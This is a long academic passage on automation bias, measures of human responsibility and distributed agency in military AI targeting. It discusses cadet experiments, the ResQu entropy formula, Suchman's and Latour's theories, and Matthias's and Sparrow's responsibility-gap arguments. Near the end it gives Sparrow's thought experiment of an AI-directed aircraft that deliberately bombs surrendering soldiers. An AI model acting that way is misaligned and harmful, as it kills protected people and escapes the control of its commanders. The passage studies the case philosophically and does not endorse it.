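Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from details of their shape. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human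 analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Respondents switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little become overconfident and don't recognise what they are missing.

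The curve is an imperfect measure of automation bias because some of the advice was right, so some switches corrected a mistake. The respondents also had good reason to want help. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have produced 2.5. When the researchers said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, respondents switched most often for a human analyst, so they did not always trust machines more than people.

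In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 percent of the time. The researchers also looked at only the rounds where the advice was wrong. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

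This large difference counts against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever software proposes, but its cause is less clear. The cadets had AI lessons and military training, but they also took the test three years later than the public did, and West Point selects its students. The researchers accept that they cannot prove training made the difference. If it did, that would support a remedy many governments have endorsed. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had signed up to a political declaration on military AI that urges them to train personnel against automation bias.

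The paper also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. This is probably an overestimate. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, and they had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine). The figure therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed with her. The researchers counted advice as followed only if somebody switched to it, so a cadet who sensibly kept her answer would count as having rejected good advice.

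Both this task and Holbrook's also asked people to commit to an answer before learning the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which people deliberate before the recommendation appears. The operator who killed the farmer had no such period, because the label was on the picture when she first looked at it. A person who approves names from a list also sees the machine's answer before forming her own, so these experiments may understate how much it affects her.

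### Feeling responsible

Advice may also change how responsible people feel. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling an action and its effects the *sense of agency*. They can ask people about it directly or measure it indirectly. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian et al., 2012) describes an indirect measure called intentional binding, based on how long the interval between an action and its result seems. The interval seems shorter to people when they act voluntarily than when something moves their body for them.

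In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), a study by researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and their colleagues, cadets played drone operators who had to weigh killing enemies against collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. However, their sense of agency, measured indirectly, rose in the difficult cases. How responsible people say they feel may therefore differ from what can be inferred from their behaviour.

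In a follow-up study, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers a similar task, with either four or 15 seconds to decide. They rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100, averaging 69.11 with AI advice and 75.22 without it. Having only four seconds also lowered the average rating, from 73.26 to 70.82.

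These drops are statistically significant but small, at 6 and 2.5 points on a 200-point scale. Participants who had four seconds to decide and advice from a machine still felt largely responsible. Salatino and colleagues had also predicted that time pressure would make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions. For attack rates, they report only that people attacked more in some kinds of scenario than in others, and with 36 participants their analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

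A field study of ethical advice to military personnel, *Robots in the moral loop*, found much less deference. Participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. But people can report only the influence they notice, so the operator in the farmer's case might sincerely say that she looked for herself and saw a gun, even if the software had influenced her.

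The studies also tested trust in different kinds of machine output. Someone may reject a machine's advice on whether an attack is right but accept without question its classification of the man as armed. An attack on the farmer required only that someone accept the false classification.

### How far the experiments resemble combat

| Study | Participants | What they had to do | Main difference from approving real targets |
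|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and 423 people online | Remember whether a symbol had marked a photograph as enemy or civilian | Nothing in the photograph itself showed who was there, and the advice was random |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 members of the public | Recognise an aircraft by its shape | A fixed guide settled the answer, and most people were barely better than chance |
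| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets | The same aircraft task | Better participants, but a survey that took a median of 12 minutes |
| Salatino and colleagues | 36 Belgian cadets and officers | Decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risks | The scenario supplied the facts that a real operator would have to establish |

Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble how armies identify targets. The aircraft task is closer to air defence than to the targeting decisions in Gaza or Uruzgan, and it resembles the decision of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

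These experiments differ from real use most in their length. No participant used a system for weeks, saw it succeed hundreds of times, had a commander waiting for more targets, or feared for friends on the ground. Most of those conditions would probably make people agree with the software more often. Real reviewers can also sometimes ask for another camera view or another day, which the participants could not do.

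### Measuring the human share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018), by two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposes a way to quantify a person's *causal* responsibility, meaning their actual influence on what happens. The measure depends on how well someone could predict the outcome from the machine's output alone. If they could predict it perfectly, the human reviewer contributed nothing.

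They express this with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. An outcome that is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For an outcome with two possibilities, one of which has probability *p*, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Let Y be the software's classification, "target" or "not a target", and Z the outcome, attack or no attack. The human share is then:

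share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Before anyone knows the software's classification, the uncertainty about whether an attack will happen is H(Z). Once somebody knows the classification, the remaining uncertainty is H(Z | Y). In this model the person always makes the final decision, so any remaining uncertainty comes from her.

Suppose that the software classifies half of all cases as targets and a reviewer overrides 5 percent of its classifications, equally often in each direction. Attacks then happen in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once an observer knows the classification, he can predict the outcome with 95 percent confidence:

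H(Z | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

The human share is about 0.29. If the reviewer overrides only 1 percent of classifications, the same calculation gives about 0.08.

The person's share can be much larger than the fraction of cases they decide. Someone who overrides one case in 20 has a share of more than a quarter, because even rare overrides make the outcome much less predictable. In Holbrook's first experiment, the students' final answers matched the robot's in about 79 percent of rounds. If "enemy" and "ally" were about equally common, the formula gives the students a share of roughly 0.75, even though they gave way in most disagreements and became much less accurate when they did.

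### The dice-roller and the careful checker

Now compare several reviewers of the same software, which again classifies half of all cases as targets.

| Reviewer | Share |
|---|---|
| Approves everything without looking | 0 |
| Checks every case thoroughly and finds that the software is always right | 0 |
| Overrides the 5 percent of cases in which the software is wrong | 0.29 |
| Rolls a 20-sided die and overrides whenever it shows a 1 | 0.29 |
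| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of what the software recommends | 0 |

A person who overrides the software at random therefore scores as well as one who catches every error, and one who decides by coin toss gets the full score. A careful checker who agrees with the software scores as badly as someone who never looked. The reviewer in the last row reverses every decision, but her share is zero because her decisions can be predicted exactly from the software's output.

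Douer and Meyer could answer that operators who decide by rolling dice are irrelevant. When they apply the measure to weapons, they assume a rational operator who knows how capable the software is and wants the best result. Such a person overrides the software only when her own information justifies it. They also designed the measure to predict a person's average influence over many future cases, so that engineers can compare designs before anyone is hurt, and not to judge one operator after one strike.

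This answers part of the objection. A predicted share near zero is useful to an engineer because it means the outcomes would be almost the same without the person. But Douer and Meyer also say that their general model needs no assumption about rationality, can be estimated from observed behaviour, and can measure how "meaningful" human involvement is. By that measure, an army would score better if its reviewers rejected a few names at random each day.

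Their model is more convincing on what determines a rational reviewer's share. It assigns the reviewer and the software each a *detection sensitivity*, a measure of how well they can tell targets from non-targets. If the software's sensitivity is more than twice the reviewer's, her share falls below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If hers is more than three times the software's, she determines nearly everything. The reviewer and the software's designers may also weigh errors differently. If she minds killing civilians much more than they did, she will defer less to the software, which can raise her share to between 40 and 50 percent even when the software is three times as sensitive.

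These results depend on the person and the software observing unrelated properties of the scene, such as how something looks and what radio signals it emits. The farmer's operator had no evidence beyond the software's, so she could add only better judgement of it. Douer and Meyer draw a similar lesson for designers, that people have a significant share only when they contribute something the software lacks, such as independent information.

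Their model also gives the same share whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless someone objects. Both arrangements leave the final word with a person, but Sharkey ranks the second lower, partly because it leaves less time to act. The paper acknowledges that the model ignores time, so the model cannot settle that disagreement. If the reviewer falls asleep, the weapon still fires under the second arrangement but not under the first.

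### Names that never reach the reviewer

If an analyst counts only the names on a list of proposed targets, the software's output is always "target", so knowing it removes no uncertainty. Any reviewer who rejects even one name then has a share of 1. To get a meaningful share, the analyst also has to count everyone the software considered but did not list.

The classifier scanned 20,000 people and flagged 1,090, of whom only 95 were combatants. The reviewer sees only the flagged people. If she rejects 5 percent of them, her share is about 0.05, far lower than in the even-odds example, because the software classified the other 18,910 people without her review. If she rejects the 995 civilians and no one else, her share rises to about 0.53. A colleague who rejects 995 people at random has the same share, but about 87 of the 95 attacks he approves will be on civilians.

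An older measure that Douer and Meyer discuss gives people more credit for agreeing. It applies to a single past event and gives each participant a score of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to other people's actions that would have made that participant's action decisive. If an attack needed one reviewer's approval, her approval was already decisive, so N is 0 and she scores 1. If two reviewers approved and either approval would have been enough, each scores one half. A reviewer who checked the target carefully gets the same score as one who approved it without looking.

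Detection sensitivity separates those two people because it depends on what the reviewer would have done with a bad proposal, which neither formula takes into account. It is zero for the dice-roller and for anyone who approves everything, and high for a careful checker even on a day when all the proposals are good. An army could estimate it by adding proposals it knew to be wrong to a reviewer's list, with a safeguard to stop any attack on them, and comparing how often she rejected those with how often she rejected sound ones. Airports test luggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

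Airports know which weapons are fake, but an army testing its reviewers would need proposed targets whose status it had established independently of both the software and the reviewer. That is difficult when the question is whether a man is a fighter. Holbrook and colleagues warn against records that assume the people killed in strikes were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. If an army used such records to check its reviewers' decisions, a reviewer who had approved the attack on the farmer would be marked correct.

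## Distributed agency

Douer and Meyer's formula divides a decision between a reviewer and her software, so anyone who uses it must already know where the boundary between them lies. Suchman and Weber think this boundary itself needs explaining. They hold the theory of distributed agency, in which agency, the capacity to act, belongs to a *configuration*, a particular arrangement of people, devices, procedures and institutions, rather than to any one person or device in it.

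### The argument in three steps

Suchman and Weber want to widen the "frame or unit of analysis" in debates about autonomous weapons, as they write in the draft that Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line* quotes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Capacities to act arise from particular configurations of people and things.
2. Autonomy is therefore not an inner property of a person or a device, but an effect of how people arrange and describe the two.
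3. Anyone who judges autonomy or responsibility should therefore examine the whole configuration.

Suchman writes in The Scholar & Feminist Online, "It is in our relations that our capacities for action emerge." The farmer's case illustrates this claim. The operator could not have reached a man in a distant field without the drone, and the drone would have had nobody to follow if she had not marked him. Killing him also required a radio link, a procedure for marking targets and an army to launch the drone.

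The claim about autonomy is bolder because it covers people as well as machines. Suchman's *Agencies in Technology Design* uses a line from Barad as its motto: "Agency is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world." In her briefing for the United Nations, Suchman says that autonomy is best understood as a capacity that particular configurations make possible, not as a capacity of an individual human or machine. On this view, the operator's power to decide depends on the configuration she is part of, as does the drone's power to steer.

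If that is right, an investigator should spend less time on whether the operator or the drone was autonomous and more on what the arrangement allowed the operator to know and do. According to Suchman's briefing, the key question about any such system is what conditions it provides for human responsibility.

### How machines came to be "autonomous"

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". Enlightenment philosophers, above all Immanuel Kant, used it for people who govern themselves by reason. Suchman and Weber trace how engineers came to apply it to robots.

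Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, grew partly out of Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor. Wiener described gunners and guns in the same terms, which seemed to leave little room for a self-governing individual. But in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argued that Wiener wanted to keep the self-governing individual and to model machines on that individual too.

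Early robots sensed, planned and then acted. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, mapped a room and made a plan before it moved. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, Ronald Arkin (who later proposed an "ethical governor" for weapons) and others developed *behaviour-based robotics*, which largely did without the map and the plan. One simple routine might turn the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. A visitor would see the robot exploring the room, although no part of it contained a plan to explore, and its behaviour depended as much on the furniture as on the robot itself.

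Suchman and Weber argue that both movements challenged the Enlightenment idea of an independent individual who thinks before acting, but repeated parts of it when they set out to build autonomous machines. For example, an engineer could show that a robot's behaviour came from its surroundings and then credit the robot alone with autonomy.

*Human–machine autonomies* analyses a Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems, and opens with a passage from it about a shift from automatic systems that need human control to autonomous ones "able to make decisions and react without human interaction". An earlier edition of the roadmap, which Suchman quotes, describes autonomous systems as "self-directed toward a goal" and, in the same sentence, as governed by laws and strategies that direct their behaviour. Somebody has to write those laws and strategies, so the systems are less self-directed than the term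 suggests.

The word "autonomy" has several meanings, which is part of the trouble. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* distinguishes the roboticist's sense, performing tasks independently, from the philosopher's, choosing one's own goals. A wandering robot is autonomous only in the first sense. Suchman uses a third sense for people, directing oneself in conditions that no rule fully specifies. This sense suits soldiers, who rarely choose the goals of a war but constantly have to work out what an order means in their situation.

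The history of the word "autonomous" is useful because it shows how ambiguous the word is. A general who hears that a drone is autonomous may think it makes decisions, when the engineer meant only that nobody has to steer it. The history cannot show which meaning is correct, or that robots lack what the word now describes.

### Does needing an arrangement make autonomy relational?

The shootdown of the F/A-18 in Iraq supports the claim that capacities to act arise from configurations of people and machines. Patriot's automatic mode and the tactical director's order, combined with a false missile track in the system, brought down an American jet and killed its pilot. Neither the mode nor the order would have fired anything alone. An engineer who examined the software, the launchers and the tactical director separately might have found nothing that could fire without a deliberate decision.

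Autonomy could still be an inner property, because many abilities need the right surroundings and yet belong to the person. A swimmer needs water to swim, but even at the edge of the pool she has an ability that a non-swimmer lacks. Similarly, the operator can tell a shovel from a rifle in daylight, and she would keep that ability if she left the army.

In *The age of machine autonomy* (2023), a post for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, Thomas Christian Bächle reaches the same conclusion as Suchman and Weber by a different argument: autonomy is something people and machines enact together, not a property of either. He takes "autonomous" to mean self-sufficient and free from outside control, and argues that nothing is completely either, because even people depend on language, social rules and their bodies. *The Decomposition of Autonomy*, a lecture on drones that draws on the philosopher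 Bernard Stiegler, likewise describes people as becoming individuals by modifying habits they learned before they could reflect on them.

Both are right that complete independence is impossible. People and machines could still differ greatly in how much they can do without help, just as steel is more rigid than rubber though neither is perfectly rigid. Part of the difference between people and machines could be internal to them.

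In one sense, though, autonomy is clearly relational. Geographical Imaginations quotes a New York Times report on an experimental anti-ship missile that an American bomber launched off southern California in 2013. The crew directed the missile at first, but halfway to its destination it broke off communication. It then selected one of three ships, an unmanned freighter, and hit it. The missile was presumably running the same software before and after the break, but its connection to the crew had changed.

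The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon concern this connection, since they depend on whether the weapon selects and attacks "without further intervention". A weapon can be autonomous in this sense just as a child can be unsupervised. The child doesn't change when the babysitter leaves the room, and how well it then behaves depends a good deal on its own character. Similarly, whether the missile would find the right ship on its own depended largely on its sensors and software.

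Suchman and Weber's claim holds if autonomy means the absence of supervision, but their argument does not establish it if autonomy means the ability to cope without supervision. People who argue about weapons need both senses to work out whether anyone could have intervened and, if nobody could, how much that mattered.

The missile also shows why the choice of unit matters. The Pentagon called it semi-autonomous, arguing that humans were sufficiently represented in its targeting decisions. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns against such weapons, called it "artificial intelligence outside human control". Paul Scharre, who had led the group that wrote the Pentagon's directive, thought it fair to ask whether the missile crossed the line into autonomy. How the missile chose among ships was secret, so outsiders could not settle the facts. But the Pentagon and Gubrud could have disagreed even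 if they had agreed on all the facts, because the Pentagon was counting the people who had planned the attack and Gubrud was considering only the missile in flight.

Looking at the whole configuration does not settle who should answer for the result. A husband who forges a cheque is personally responsible for it, even though he is part of a marriage. Suchman and Weber's wording allows for this kind of individual responsibility, since they write that people always enact autonomy and responsibility *within* configurations, not that the configuration itself bears responsibility.

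### Action, cognition and mind

Readers often group Suchman and Weber with several other writers who also attribute something to a larger arrangement rather than to the individual, but these writers do not all distribute the same thing.

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, argued that action is shared between people and things. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he discussed the American dispute over whether guns kill people or people kill people, and rejected both slogans. A man who only wanted to hurt someone may want to kill once he is holding a gun. The gun changes too, because a gun in the hand is different from a gun in a drawer. Latour concluded that the actor is the man and the gun combined. Similarly, he wrote that it is the U.S. Air Force that flies, not its B-52s. For Latour, anything that makes a difference to what happens can be an actor, so a gun can be one without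 having thoughts.

In *Unthought* (2017), Hayles argues that cognition is distributed across people and machines. She defines cognition as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. Living things, including plants, and many computer systems meet this definition, but a rock or a hammer does not. A "cognitive assemblage" is an arrangement of people and devices through which interpretations flow, such as the sensors, software and engineers that manage traffic in Los Angeles. Unlike Latour, Hayles therefore distinguishes things that interpret information from things that do not. By her definition, the labelling software in the farmer's case was cognitive but the drone's warhead was not.

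In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a person's mind can include things outside the head. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed all along that the museum was on 53rd Street, as Inga did, and that his belief was partly in the notebook. Under their parity principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would count as thinking if it happened inside. They also add conditions, which Otto meets: he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote each entry because he had once accepted it.

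| Authors | What they spread | What gets something included | In the farmer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latour | Action | Making a difference to what happens | The operator, the drone, the label, the radio link |
| Hayles | Cognition | Interpreting information | The operator and the software, but not the warhead |
| Clark and Chalmers | Mind | Doing the job of part of someone's mind, with her reliance and trust | The operator, and the label only if she relied on it as Otto does on his notebook |
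| Suchman and Weber | The capacity to act | Belonging to the arrangement that makes the act possible | All of these, plus the rules, the training pictures and the institutions |

The label "armed" probably fails Clark and Chalmers's conditions, because the operator had never accepted its content before it appeared, so it is more like something a stranger told her. If prior acceptance is not essential, as Clark and Chalmers suspect, their condition of automatic trust has the odd result that the less an operator questions the software, the better its labels qualify as her own beliefs. In an operator, the trust that makes Otto's notebook part of his memory is close to what psychologists call automation bias. Treating the software as part of her mind would also turn "the software misled her" into "she believed something false", losing a distinction that an investigator would want to keep.

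### Could the farmer be part of the weapon?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa are the best-known critics of the extended mind. They accept that people constantly use notebooks, pencils and screens when they think, but deny that this makes the objects part of the thinking. They call it the *coupling-constitution fallacy* to infer that something is part of a person's thinking (constitution) because it causally interacts with the person (coupling). They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil coupled to a mathematician would think that two and two make four. *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) argues that real thinking involves states that have meaning in their own right, while the writing in Otto's notebook has meaning only because people give it one.

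Clark replied that nobody had claimed pencils think. The question, he said, was whether a pencil could be part of a system that thinks, as a brain cell can be part of a thinking brain without having thoughts itself.

The criticism also applies to distributed agency. In the farmer's case, the drone's infrared detector picked up his body heat, and its guidance software corrected course whenever he moved. During the last part of the flight, he was more tightly coupled to the drone than the operator was, because her link had gone down. If coupling were enough to make someone part of an agent, the farmer would have been part of the agent that killed him. The same problem arises with Wiener's predictor, because the enemy pilot's swerves drove its corrections.

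Latour could accept some of this. The farmer's steps affected where the drone went, which is all Latour requires of an actor. But then the victim of an attack can also be an actor in it, so the idea is of little use for determining who carried it out.

Suchman and Weber could give a better answer. A configuration in their sense involves roles that people have assigned, not just causal contact. Someone gave the operator a screen and the authority to mark targets, and someone built the drone to follow her mark. Nobody gave the farmer a role in the attack, so he is its object and not a member of the configuration. This answer avoids the absurd result of counting him as a member, but it makes membership depend on what people designed, ordered and authorised, so the human contribution no longer looks like one among many.

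### Joined but not alike

If every device, rule and radio link has agency, it is hard to see how anyone could single out a person. Pickering (2023), a sociologist who places his work alongside Latour's and Barad's, offers a partial answer by separating a minimal concept of agency, common in science and technology studies, from higher-level ones that involve pursuing goals and adapting. The radio link has agency in the minimal sense, because its failure changed what happened. A torpedo that corrects its course might have a little more, though neither has to resemble a person to have agency.

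In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman (2007) asks how particular practices make people and machines seem similar or different, rather than whether machines are like people. She argues that people and artefacts do not shape each other in the same way, so a theory can treat them as joined without treating them as symmetrical. In their draft, Suchman and Weber argue that human and machine agency are inseparable in modern war, but that it is still necessary to mark out human agency and responsibility in politics, law and ethics.

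People drew the border between France and Spain, and it still determines which country's courts try a thief. People can likewise draw a line around human responsibility without having found it in nature.

Suchman and Weber still need to justify drawing the line of responsibility around people. If practices create the line, a parliament could in principle draw it around the drone and declare the drone responsible. One reply is that this would achieve nothing, because a drone doesn't mind being punished and cannot make amends. Another is Suchman's point that people, unlike machines, can judge how a rule applies to an unforeseen case. Both replies are sensible, but they rely on abilities that people have and drones lack, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agency is never an attribute of anyone. The arguments against autonomous weapons seem to need only the weaker claim that people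 exercise their abilities well or badly depending on the arrangement around them.

The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* uses "distributed agency" differently from Suchman. It places forms of distributed agency along a spectrum, from more room for human agency to more room for machine agency. On this view, people lose agency as machines gain it. The computer-timed rifle is a counterexample, because a shooter who gives up the timing may gain control over the result. Suchman's version suits such cases better because it concerns what each arrangement makes possible and does not treat agency as a fixed amount to be divided.

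### The case against machine agency

Other philosophers hold that machines have no agency at all and that saying otherwise hides people's decisions. Fenoglio (2026) defends such a position in *Asymmetric Communication*. He writes about language models, but much of his argument also applies to weapons.

Fenoglio thinks it is a category mistake to describe a language model as an agent that pursues goals. Only people judge whether its output is correct, only people are accountable for what happens, and the output has standing only if a person takes it up. In his view, the machine has no place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. To make a commitment, someone must be open to challenge and sanctions, and bear the consequences when others withdraw their trust. No test of ability could show that a machine has a place in this practice, so a more powerful model would be no closer to having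 one. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a place.

His account fits decision-support software well. The word "armed" on a screen had no effect on the farmer until the operator accepted it as a reason to mark him. The account fits an autonomous weapon less easily, because a match in the sensor data triggers an attack whether or not anybody takes it up. Fenoglio could say that the person who activates the weapon takes up all its later outputs in advance. That seems a fair description, but she would then be endorsing judgments that do not exist yet and that she will have no chance to assess.

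Sales talk provides the best evidence that describing machines as agents can hide human decisions. At a trade fair in Tel Aviv in 2014, Lieutenant Colonel Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries promoted a drone that dives on its target and explodes. He called it a UAV that "thinks and decides for itself" and said it could even surprise an operator who was not clear about its logic. He also presented it as an advantage that the operator need not "deal with all sorts of dilemmas", according to a report quoted in Geographical Imaginations. The phrase "thinks and decides for itself" leaves out the people who wrote the drone's logic and the people who would choose to launch it with an operator who did not understand that logic.

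The New York Times wrote that the anti-ship missile "decided which of three ships to attack". Without the verb "decided", the sentence could say that engineers set criteria for choosing among ships and that the missile hit the ship that met them. This version is better because it includes the people involved, but it omits that the choice came after the crew had lost the means to change it. A good description would mention both the engineers and the timing, and could still avoid the word "decided".

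Bode and Huelss argue that autonomous weapons are more than tools for militaries because they also shape what people come to regard as an appropriate use of force. Someone who denies that weapons are agents can accept this, since things that aren't agents can still affect how people behave. A wide, straight road, for example, makes drivers go faster.

### Where the two camps agree

Suchman is closer to the deniers than her vocabulary suggests. One of her statements, that no machine acts outside its relations with people, gave Suchman and Thimm (2024) their title. She objects to treating agency as something a weapon has by itself. Even the anti-ship missile, alone over the sea, was following criteria that people had written and flying towards an area where people had sent it. She and Sharkey have also criticised what they call "wishful mnemonics", names that imply a program can do more than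 it does. Suchman's example is "sense, think and act", which could describe either a factory arm that repeats one movement in a cage or a robot on a battlefield.

Suchman (2018) also says that the threat is the gradual, mundane automation of weapons, above all of the identification of people as targets, rather than a humanoid robot like the Terminator. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, similarly describe weapons completely beyond human control as largely "a conceptual possibility rather than an actual military reality". None of these writers thinks that a machine could take over responsibility from the people who build and use it.

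In their theories, too, Fenoglio and Suchman agree that agency depends on relations. Fenoglio thinks people confer the standing to make commitments on one another in a shared practice, and he doesn't think they have a special inner quality that machines lack. But he and Suchman disagree about which relations count. Fenoglio counts relations between people who can challenge one another and demand reasons, which excludes a radio link. Suchman includes the radio link because the operator can do less without it.

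An investigator needs Suchman's set of relations to find out why the farmer died, because it includes the link, the label and the infrared detector. She needs Fenoglio's set, which contains only people, to find out who can be asked to justify his death.

The two approaches could still lead to different inquiries. A denier would look for human decisions and find many, such as the choice of categories, the approval of the drone and the order to patrol that field. Someone following Suchman would also look for things that nobody decided. The people who drew up the software's categories chose "armed", but they may never have considered a category for farm tools such as shovels. The lack of one is part of the reason the operator saw a gunman.

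## Moral responsibility when control and perception are shared

Nobody decided to leave shovels out of the software's categories, but someone may still be to blame for never thinking about farm tools when the drone was going to fly over farms. That depends on what the people involved could have known and done.

### Control and knowledge

Control and knowledge are the two classic conditions for moral blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) says roughly that a person must know the particular facts surrounding his action and be able to decide freely between suitable alternatives. Most people would excuse a driver whose brakes fail without warning, because he could not stop. They would also excuse a host whose guest reacts to nuts that the packet did not list, because she did not know they were there.

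Mixed control threatens the first condition because, after the link dropped, the operator could not have saved the farmer even if the farmer had waved the shovel at the camera. The label was part of the reason she took him for a gunman, which shows how mixed perception threatens the second condition.

A person may have control without knowledge, or the reverse. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown caused the launch without knowing it. Someone who watches a missile fly towards a bus and cannot recall it knows what is happening but has no control over it.

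A person can be responsible for a harm without having control or knowledge at the moment it happens. A driver who has fallen asleep has no control over his car when it hits someone, but we blame him if he set off exhausted. A surgeon who removes the wrong kidney because she never read the chart is not excused by her ignorance. The operator's lack of control at the end therefore excuses her only if it was reasonable to mark a target for a drone that might lose its link, and her ignorance excuses her only if she could not reasonably have found out more. Much of the dispute about responsibility gaps is about how far back one may look for control and knowledge.

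### Machines that learn

A responsibility gap arises when blame seems due for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being blamed. Matthias introduces the idea with ordinary machines, writing that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user because it specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is at fault, as when a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals taking 20 minutes each way, loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Society then bears the loss.

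Machines that keep learning while in use upset this arrangement. The argument runs:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it.
2. She has enough control only if she can predict how it will behave.
3. When a machine changes its own rules during use, neither its maker nor its user can predict its particular actions.
4. So nobody can justly answer for those actions.

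One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Another is a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Such machines learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. A human supervisor is little help if the machine receives better information than she does or works too fast for her to follow. Matthias thinks that society will not give up these machines, so it will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

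The step from control to prediction is weak. The lift's maker could not foresee that it would strand this executive on this morning, but he could foresee that it would sometimes strand people. Matthias rejects this reasoning. He writes that even if 97 percent of lifts perform almost perfectly, the figure is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help to settle who is responsible. But people often blame each other for taking statistical risks. They would blame a man who fires a rifle into a crowd, even though he cannot predict whom he will hit. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, saying that the maker might be responsible for *selling* the lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

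The same distinction applies to the software that labelled the farmer. Its developer could not have predicted that it would mistake this shovel in this field for a weapon, but he could have tested how often it labels tools as weapons. That test does not require examining the inside of the neural network.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to the military in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no targeting error. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they can't justify the act. Sparrow asks who should be tried for the war crime.

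1. A just war requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, because an autonomous machine is able to make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, just as grown children do things their parents did not teach them.
3. The commander cannot, because her orders influence what the machine does but do not determine it.
4. The machine cannot, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and a machine that does not suffer cannot undergo punishment.
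5. So using such machines in war is unethical.

Sparrow bases the premise about just war on respect. He thinks that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody is answerable for the decision to kill them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to a weapon that *typically* leaves no one responsible.

Sparrow, who sets a stricter condition than Matthias, argues that a responsibility gap opens only when the machine really chooses its targets. Using a merely unpredictable weapon, he says, is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who gave the order is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He compares machines that choose their targets to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not fully control them but not enough to deserve punishment themselves.

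The drone that killed the farmer is far from this middle region, and Sparrow says that existing weapons are still like artillery. But he extends a version of the problem to human decisions. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into moving icons, including friend-or-foe identification, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. The drone's operator is in much the same position, but sees a box and a label instead of an icon.

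The premises about autonomous choice don't apply to her case, because the machine only supplied a label. Her possible excuse is ignorance, which raises ordinary questions about whether she had a reason to doubt the label and whether anyone had told her how often such labels were wrong. If she had no reason for doubt because somebody withheld the error rate, that person is to blame, and there is no responsibility gap.

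### Must someone be to blame for every death?

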